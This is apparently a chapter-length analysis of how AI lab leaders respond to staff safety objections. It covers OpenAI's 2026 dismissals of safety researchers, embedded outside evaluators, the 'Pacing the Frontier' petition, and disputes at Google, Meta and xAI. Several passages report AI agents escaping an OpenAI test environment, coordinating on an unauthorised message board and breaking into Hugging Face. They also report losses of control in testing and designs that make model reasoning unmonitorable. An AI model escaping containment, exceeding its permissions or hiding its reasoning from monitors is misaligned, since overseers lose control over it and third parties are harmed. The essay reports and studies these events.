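Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO, an American radio station that summarised the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male coworker, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". The order of events doesn't show who is right, because her objection would have come before her dismissal whether OpenAI dismissed her for objecting or for discrimination.

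In July, Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems. The safety teams moved under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety staff involved earlier. The technology site Gizmodo, quoting *Wired*, reports that he also attributed the change to the pace of development. OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

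Faster releases also make the same objection more disruptive to accept. Suppose a researcher asks for a six-week test. The test would take up about a quarter of the time between releases if the company releases a model every six months, but more than two-thirds if it releases one every two months.

Gizmodo listed five people who had led safety work at OpenAI and left since May 2024, but found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to speed up its products. Whatever its cause, the turnover can weaken objections. A junior researcher often relies on a senior colleague who knows her work and will pass her concerns on to executives. When that colleague leaves, she has to build that trust with someone else.

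### The attack on Hugging Face

Also in July, some AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

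Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, when, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

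Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in their report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. So the company let outsiders examine an embarrassing failure and publish most of what they found. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics thought OpenAI should have given the outsiders more time and access.

Investigators with only six days need an employee to tell them which records exist, what the technical terms mean and whom to ask. Tomek Korbak had this job at OpenAI. The job requires many quick decisions about what to disclose, because withholding information could make the investigators miss something important, but sharing it could reveal a trade secret or a security weakness. Clear written rules would help, but Korbak and his colleagues later said that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the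 investigation.

### Altman's commitment on 12 September

On 12 September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had already said it would let outside evaluators in.

An outside evaluator who can read internal messages and talk freely to employees could help staff whose objections have no effect. The evaluator might find a warning that a manager never passed on, and the executives would then know that somebody outside the company had seen it. For this to work, employees have to feel safe talking to the evaluator.

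OpenAI was also worried about leaks that month. On 1 September, *The Information* had reported on a technique behind the company's Astra model and the concerns the technique raised about monitoring. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff monitor them by reading this "chain of thought" for signs of harmful plans. Some new designs could make the reasoning harder or impossible to read, and researchers including Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni were trying to prevent that.

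### What happened to Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A week later the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. Each also gave their own account in a post on X.

Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI to study whether people can monitor models' reasoning. He helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in its Astra models. He says that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The only reason he heard was the way he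 had communicated with METR, which he wrote was part of his job. He says OpenAI gave him no examples and put nothing in writing.

Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people. At OpenAI he took part in the Hugging Face investigation and worked with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

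Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she helped run the programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and staff at several labs later adopted the term in a petition. She says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages then appeared among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

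### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI has not responded publicly to each of these accounts. It says an investigation found that all three broke its policies on sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, quotes a spokesperson who called this a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

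The company also shared an internal memo by a research leader whom it did not name. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote. The leader praised the three researchers' work on safety and said that the dismissals had nothing to do with their speaking out. TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken, what had led to the dismissals and how OpenAI protects employees who raise safety concerns. OpenAI did not answer these questions directly.

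OpenAI's statements support part of Korbak's account. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to his communication with METR. But if the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, some of it presumably involved that work. OpenAI and Korbak may therefore agree that his contact with METR counted against him but disagree about whether he broke a rule.

The claim of repeated violations also needs more detail. OpenAI had a strong reason to dismiss an employee if she repeated a breach after a warning. The reason is weaker if investigators searched months of old messages and found several breaches that nobody had mentioned at the time. In their letter, the researchers complain that conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier had become grounds for sudden dismissal, which suggests the second situation. OpenAI has not said whether any of the three received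 a warning.

### Established facts, disputed facts and unknowns

In the table, a fact is established if neither side disputes it in public.

| Person | Established | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He was the technical contact for METR's investigation | Whether his communication with METR broke OpenAI's rules | What he told METR, and which rules applied at the time |
| Balesni | He worked with outsiders on keeping models monitorable | Whether he mishandled sensitive information | What he shared, with whom, and who had approved it |
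| Wang | She opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox | Whether this was an innocent mistake | What the access logs and her requests to IT show |
| All three | OpenAI dismissed them after an internal investigation | Whether their safety work or public statements played a part | Who made the decision, and whether colleagues who did the same things kept their jobs |

The three also deny giving *The Information* its story about less monitorable designs. They say the article harmed their own efforts to limit such designs across the industry, so they had no reason to leak it. The argument is sensible, though people sometimes leak things that turn out to hurt them. They also mention a rumour that somebody had shared a memo for the board, and say OpenAI never asked them about it. Investigators who rely on an allegation without telling the employee about it are more likely to get the facts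 wrong, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI relied on this one.

Wang's case should be the easiest to settle. The IT department's records would show when she asked for the access to be removed, and the executive's messages would show how soon she reported the email. OpenAI holds these records, and Wang lost access to them when she lost her job. The company may have good reasons not to publish them, such as privacy or the risk of a lawsuit, but it could let an independent reviewer read them and publish a conclusion.

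Several facts point towards retaliation. The three worked on safety, two had helped investigate a major failure, and all had posted on X in September about safety or slowing AI development, according to CNBC. But 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition on pacing, so publicly supporting a slowdown can't have been enough to make someone lose their job. If OpenAI wanted to punish these three for speaking, the reason must have been more specific, such as their influence or what they told outsiders.

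An ordinary search for leaks could also produce this result, even if nobody wanted to punish critics. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and a close look at their messages would show that 5 percent had broken the information rules. After a leak, investigators check the 60 employees who talk most to outside organisations, many of whom, at an AI company, work on safety. They will find about three breaches, while about 47 other employees who committed similar breaches go unchecked. Even if the investigators apply the same rule to everyone they check, it will fall hardest on staff whose jobs involve outside experts. Nobody has established that OpenAI's investigation began this way.

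This resembles OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, since he too said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. One difference is that Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, so OpenAI needs to show which of his actions went beyond that job and amounted to misconduct.

Altman's role is also unclear. Korbak names the head of safety as the person who dismissed him, and the memo came from a research leader. If they acted without Altman, the dismissals are better evidence of how OpenAI's managers treat staff than of how power affects its chief executive. If Altman ordered the dismissals, or allowed them knowing the evidence was thin, they would be direct evidence about him.

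### Agreeing with objectors after dismissing them

The letter makes three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and hold back developments that would reduce it further.
3. It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, and say clearly how employees may work with them.

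OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations. The research leader "strongly" supported them in a memo, which NPR reports OpenAI circulated to staff the day before the researchers went public. Leaders had therefore heard the recommendations and answered them quickly.

Being receptive also means not punishing objectors, and OpenAI's agreement with an objection can't show whether it punished the person who raised it. A hospital can accept a nurse's complaint about infections and still dismiss her, either with good reason, for reading patients' records without permission, or in retaliation for embarrassing her manager. The complaint and the hospital's reply would be the same in both cases. An observer therefore has to score a company's response to the objection separately from its treatment of the objector, using different evidence for each.

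Combining the two into one score would hide the damage that a dismissal can do. Suppose a lab's staff raise 20 sound objections in a year, and leaders act on 12. The lab then dismisses three critics, and the next year the remaining staff raise only 8, of which leaders act on 7. The leaders' rate of agreement has risen from 60 percent to nearly 88 percent, but they have dealt with 7 dangers instead of 12.

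OpenAI deserves some credit for its response to the objection, but less than the word "strongly" suggests. It had already publicly committed to much of what the letter asked for. Altman had promised access for outside evaluators in September, and the letter quotes the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures". Accepting these recommendations in a memo therefore required little more of the company. The request to hold back developments that reduce monitorability could require much more, because it might mean giving up a better model. OpenAI's public statement on that subject was vaguer than the memo. The company said it agreed with the letter's "ethos" and would keep investing in the work.

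The fairest score for OpenAI's treatment of the objectors is "unknown". The three lost their jobs, which is usually the most serious penalty a company can impose, but the reason may have been legitimate. OpenAI could improve its score by showing that it had applied clear rules evenly. Until it does, other employees have to guess why the three were dismissed, and some may decide that talking to outside experts isn't worth the risk. "Raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next," Wang wrote. Even a justified dismissal can have this chilling effect if colleagues don't know the reason for it. The researchers say that their former colleagues are already afraid, but they were no longer at the company to see how many.

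### The outside evaluators OpenAI chose

OpenAI's actions in November are better evidence of how seriously it took the first recommendation. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it has not done so. OpenAI also chose Apollo, which Balesni had helped to found.

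The terms are much narrower than "employee-like access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the two are not comparable. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee could read about a problem even if OpenAI's managers played it down.

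Apollo has more time and people. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo has the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work.

The rules on talking to employees matter most for staff objections. NPR reports that OpenAI has approved a list of people who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An engineer who thinks her manager has suppressed a warning therefore can't take it to Apollo in confidence unless she is already on the list. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or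 Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

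Mowshowitz thinks that the assessors are well chosen and the work is valuable, but that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. Even so, outsiders have more access than in the summer, when three investigators had six days. The pilot also meets part of the third recommendation by giving staff written rules for dealing with these four organisations. Those rules are clearer and more restrictive than the ones Korbak says he worked under.

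By the end of November, OpenAI had not published the findings of its investigation into the three researchers, and apparently no legal claim by any of them had become public. Congressman Greg Casar said in October that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", but Nolan reports that the law would probably not protect disclosures to a private safety group.

### California's allegations

In November, California sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. It alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak to contain its models. It says OpenAI recently admitted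 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company obstructed the state's investigation by providing little beyond public material.

The state makes these allegations "on information and belief" and has yet to prove them, and it has an interest in winning the case. The complaint includes one piece of OpenAI's own account, that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The closest thing to a reply about the company's culture is the October memo, which was written before the lawsuit and says that OpenAI has always encouraged staff to raise safety concerns.

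The state could prove its case without showing that executives rejected objections from staff. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI missed the signs, the failure came before anyone could object, and the remedy would be better monitoring. If an engineer saw them and a manager told her to carry on, that would be a clear example of leaders discounting a warning. The state could ask for messages from those weeks to find out which happened, much as Musk's lawsuit brought out the records of Altman's dismissal.

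## Comparing how different labs answered their staff

OpenAI's disputes can't show whether Altman listens less than the heads of other labs. Musk's lawsuit opened OpenAI's files, but nobody has opened its rivals' files in the same way, and scandals at different companies involve different objections, some much stronger than others. Comparisons are fairer when staff at several labs make the same request in the same week, because every leader then faces the same arguments and news. Observers can also count the leaders who agree as well as those who refuse.

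Comparing responses to a shared request still can't isolate the effect of power. Agreeing to the request may be much harder for one company than another, and leaders can see how their rivals respond before they answer. With only five labs, Musk and Zuckerberg would be the two least receptive leaders about one time in ten even if control had no effect on how leaders respond, because five leaders form ten possible pairs.

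### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

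Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it, but did not want one now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers did not ask any company to slow down.

The list had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. They included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Willison wrote about it in early August, and it was 1,386 in a September copy of *Pacing the Frontier*.

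Many signers were executives. Amodei signed, along with his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Ben Mann. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, also signed. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, added his name later. Amodei was the only one of the five labs' heads among the prominent names at the top of the list.

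In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter by the first evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The estimate is rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn and some Google signers may work outside DeepMind. A low share is also hard to interpret, because employees may disagree with the letter, fear their managers, or not have seen it.

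On the first day, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signers, withheld their names, even though senior executives at four of the labs had signed openly. Some may have feared their managers, while others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. The list gives the employers of anonymous signers, so anyone could compare how often staff at each lab withheld their names.

### How the leaders responded to the petition

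OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement.

Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied by the time CNN published its story, which ABC7 carried as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Google's silence may mean little, since Hassabis had recently proposed an international body to set standards for new models. Musk had endorsed that idea, but Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's company was conspicuously missing from the list of signers.

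Zuckerberg publicly disagreed with the petition. On the day his chief scientist, Zhao, signed it, he complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He also argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", Semafor reports. He gave reasons that a signer could dispute, so his disagreement alone does not show that he failed to listen. The September copy of the petition still lists Zhao as chief scientist of Meta AI, which is a mildly good sign about how Meta treated him, although the site may not update titles.

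OpenAI and Anthropic gave up very little by supporting the petition. It asked Washington to act but set no deadline and no limit on any model. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. By mid-July, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all published arguments for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Their support for the petition is therefore weak evidence of whether staff can change a leader's mind.

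Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the labs "could just stop". The signers answered that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 10 to 5 percent if every lab slowed down, but only to 9 percent if one lab did, and that lab would lose its lead. A leader could sincerely want the general slowdown and still refuse to go first, though a leader who never intended to slow down could endorse the petition just as easily.

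The companies' later actions are more informative. OpenAI stopped training the model involved in the break-in. In September Altman wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs (ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026)). Yet OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, as Nolan reports. This could be consistent with Altman's statement if the company trained the new model more slowly than it had planned. Its original and revised schedules would show whether it did.

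### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders for a much larger concession. The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use AI models in ways that Anthropic had refused to allow. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", the employees urged their leaders to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people autonomously without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

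OpenAI made a deal with the department hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Fortune reports that OpenAI seemed to accept terms Anthropic had rejected. Altman said the agreement preserved both limits, but OpenAI had accepted any lawful use of its models and relied partly on existing law to enforce the limits. Anthropic had wanted the contract itself to forbid the uses it objected to, and Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

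After criticism from staff and the public, OpenAI changed the deal's wording on surveillance within days, and Altman admitted the company had rushed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned in March and said the issues had deserved more deliberation. Altman had less formal control than Zuckerberg or Musk, but he still went ahead with the deal and made the concession only afterward.

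At Google, more than 100 AI employees also wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the limits that Anthropic had set. The Decoder reports that Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. In April, more than 560 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, arguing that their technology could otherwise contribute to surveillance or autonomous weapons without their knowledge. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* adds that the signers included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind, and that Google was reportedly close to a deal with the department for such work.

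Google had responded differently in 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used Google's software to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Page and Brin held a majority of Alphabet's votes throughout, and Pichai ran Google in both 2018 and 2026, so a change in voting control does not explain why Google became less willing to give up military work.

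Anthropic's case shows that a lab leader can accept a large loss to keep a limit he believes in. Amodei gave up the contract, and his company ended up in a legal fight with the government. Employees of rival labs signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. His refusal fits the experiments by Galinsky and colleagues in which powerful people resisted outside pressure, but it is weaker evidence of how he treats staff who want him to do something he opposes.

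### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September tested Amodei on that point, because Coxon criticised his own employer and any real remedy would require large sacrifices. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, then resigned six weeks later and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful.

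Coxon gave up his equity to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Employees who leave before their shares vest normally lose them, so this loss does not show that Anthropic punished him. But his objection was expensive for him, which makes it harder to dismiss as a bid for attention.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of what he wrote. Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

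Marks also observed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, power has not stopped Anthropic's leaders from worrying about the danger. But this is one employee's impression, and Anthropic may have promoted people who were already worried when they joined. Even if leaders share an objector's fears, they can still reject every remedy she proposes.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) takes this remark as proof that the two men had never disagreed about the facts.

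Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

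Coxon may have influenced the timing, but Amodei gave two other reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. A plan this detailed also probably took longer than four days to prepare, so the whole essay shouldn't be treated as a concession to Coxon.

Amodei did not accept that Anthropic should leave the race. In November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei proposed laws that would, among other things,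 limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

The main disagreement is about what a careful company achieves by competing. Coxon thinks the race forces it to cut corners, while Amodei thinks it can pull its rivals towards better practices, partly because they compete for the same staff. Altman's promise of similar access for evaluators, made on the same day as Amodei's, somewhat supports Amodei's view. But OpenAI later granted much narrower access than its promise suggested, so a rival can copy a commitment without following through to the same extent.

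Judged by the signs of receptivity, Amodei heard the objection and answered it with reasons that Coxon could dispute. It is less certain whether he weighed it. Admitting outside evaluators was a more substantial step than endorsing a petition, because they may expose mistakes and could leak secrets. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic delayed any model because of what Coxon or his colleagues said. They would also need to see Hubinger's and Marks's later duties, pay and access to computing to know whether speaking hurt them at work.

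### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy included some of what its critics wanted. The company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' abilities. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed the company to publishing regular reports on risk.

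Kaplan told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy, publicly defended it and argued that commitments a company could not realistically keep alone had created bad incentives. For example, a company might be tempted to interpret the evidence generously so that it never had to pause. Karnofsky is an employee, but he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his support is weak evidence of what employees in general thought.

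Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned about two weeks before the company announced the change. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, including inside the organisation, to let values govern actions. He did not mention the pause commitment, so linking his resignation to it would be a guess. Anthropic has not published a survey of how many employees supported the decision.

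The change matters for objectors even if Kaplan's argument is correct. Under the old policy, a researcher who thought a model had become too capable for its safeguards could point to a written rule, and needed only to show that its condition for a pause was met. Now she has to persuade Amodei that pausing is wise. His assurance that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed in safe AI leaves the decision with the people whose judgment she is questioning.

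### Google's dispute with Gebru and Mitchell

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Google faced a dispute over objections to large language models. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several co-authors that year, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of ever larger language models, including biased output and environmental costs. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had reviewed it and how, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions.

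Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation immediately and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues. She said the company had fired her. Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had submitted it without leaving enough time for review. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place at Google, but he did not say the company had been wrong to end her employment.

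Mitchell searched her work account for evidence about how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her out in January 2021 and dismissed her the next month, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its dismissals in 2026. In both cases, the alleged breach concerned information, the dismissed employees worked on AI risks, and outsiders could not check whether the company treated other staff the same way.

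Google answered the objection, since Dean gave reasons for rejecting the paper, and the company later promised to change how it reviews research and handles departures. It treated the objectors much worse, at least judging by the effects, because both leaders of the team lost their jobs within three months. Dean and other research managers made the decisions that became public. Page and Brin held voting control but had no visible part in the dispute, so the dispute is poor evidence about how their control affects whether Google's leaders listen to objections.

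Google's staff may still remember the Gebru dispute. More than 100 employees appealed to Dean in a 2026 letter, even though he had defended the company's treatment of Gebru. Their letter suggests that the dispute had not silenced everyone, but it cannot show how many others decided to keep quiet.

### Objections at Meta and xAI

The best-documented objections at Meta are about harm to young users, because lawsuits have made internal messages public. According to a complaint by several American states, in 2020 Zuckerberg rejected a plan to ban Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. He said people wanted the filters and he had seen no data showing harm. Margaret Stewart, a vice president of design, replied that she would support his decision but thought it was wrong given the risks. Meta disputes the states' account of its attitude to young people's safety.

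Stewart's objection reached the person who could act on it, who refused and explained why. No colleague could overrule him. This fits the prediction about concentrated power, although a chief executive without special shares might have refused for the same commercial reasons.

In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta employees had warned that the company's chatbots could engage in sexual role-play with children. It also reported that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser restrictions to make the bots more engaging. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. The company tightened its rules after press reports and pressure from politicians, and in January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. As with OpenAI's exit agreements, the largest changes came after outsiders learned of the problem.

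Reports about xAI rely much more on anonymous sources. In January 2026, after users had got its chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, CNN reported that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on the image generator. Several members of the small safety team had left around that time. The next month, former employees told *The Verge* that safety work at xAI had almost disappeared. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job. Former employees may have grievances, and their accounts do not show which objections reached Musk or how he answered the people who raised them.

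Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. These reports are unexpected given his stated views, and they are a reason to judge leaders by specific decisions instead of by how worried they sound.

No comparable group of employees at xAI has objected in public. Staff may agree with Musk, or they may expect him to dismiss anyone who criticises him. The people most worried about safety may also have left already or never applied. The earlier lack of public criticism at Anthropic was also hard to interpret, because the company had used agreements that barred some departing employees from criticising it. One of its co-founders acknowledged these agreements in 2024 and said that former staff were free to raise safety concerns. An anonymous survey with the same questions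 at every lab would distinguish agreement from fear much better than a count of public critics.

Altman and Amodei supported "Pacing the Frontier" and Zuckerberg did not, which partly fits the prediction about power. But agreeing was easier for them than for Zuckerberg, who had built his public case on making powerful AI widely available. Leaders with less control also refused costly requests from staff or granted only part of them. In the table, "cost" means what the company would likely lose in money, time or strategy.

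| Lab and request | Leader's control | Cost of the request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tools to pace AI | Altman has no block of votes | Low; OpenAI helped with the wording | Endorsed |
| OpenAI: limits on military use | Same | High | Made a deal, then tightened its wording |
| Anthropic: tools to pace AI | Amodei shares control with six co-founders | Low; Anthropic already wanted them | Amodei signed |
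| Anthropic: Coxon's call to stop racing | Same | Very high | Amodei agreed in part and admitted evaluators, but rejected a pause |
| Google: tools to pace AI | Hassabis answers to Pichai; Page and Brin hold most votes | Low | No immediate company reply; senior staff signed |
| Google: limits on military use | Same | High | Reportedly close to a deal on classified work by April |
| Google: the 2020 paper on language models | Research managers decided; Page and Brin held most votes | Low to moderate | Refused; both team leaders lost their jobs |
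| Meta: tools to pace AI | Zuckerberg holds most votes | Low in money, but contrary to his strategy | No company comment; Zuckerberg argued against a slowdown |
| Meta: stricter limits on chatbots | Same | Moderate | Reported resistance, which Meta denies; stricter rules after outside pressure |
| xAI: tools to pace AI | Musk holds most votes | Low | No known response to the petition |
| xAI: stricter limits on Grok | Same | Moderate | Reported resistance from Musk |

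## Testing power against other explanations

Anyone who refuses a safety objection at a lab must have the power to refuse it, so refusals would come from powerful people whether or not power makes leaders worse at listening. Testing whether it does requires knowing what else could have caused the refusals and where the explanations lead to different predictions.

### What each explanation predicts

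| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power lowers the weight a leader gives to advice | He listens less after gaining control and more after losing it, whatever the request costs | His answers stay the same when his control changes |
| Competition and money make concessions costly | Leaders grant cheap requests and refuse costly ones, however much control they have | Leaders still refuse once a rule binds all their rivals |
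| Leaders disagree on the merits | They give specific reasons, and independent experts often side with them | They admit that the objector is right and still refuse |
| Companies enforce confidentiality | Staff who share secrets lose their jobs whether or not they have objected to anything | Objectors lose their jobs for things their colleagues do freely |
| Confident people become leaders | The leader dismissed advice before he had control and goes on doing so if he loses it | He listened well until he gained control |

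A leader's refusal to delay a launch can have more than one explanation. He may refuse because rivals are close behind, and his control of the votes may mean that nobody can make him reconsider. Control can also change what he is able to do without changing his judgment. That would be the case if he put the risk from each new model at 2 percent both before and after gaining control, but stopped delaying launches only afterwards.

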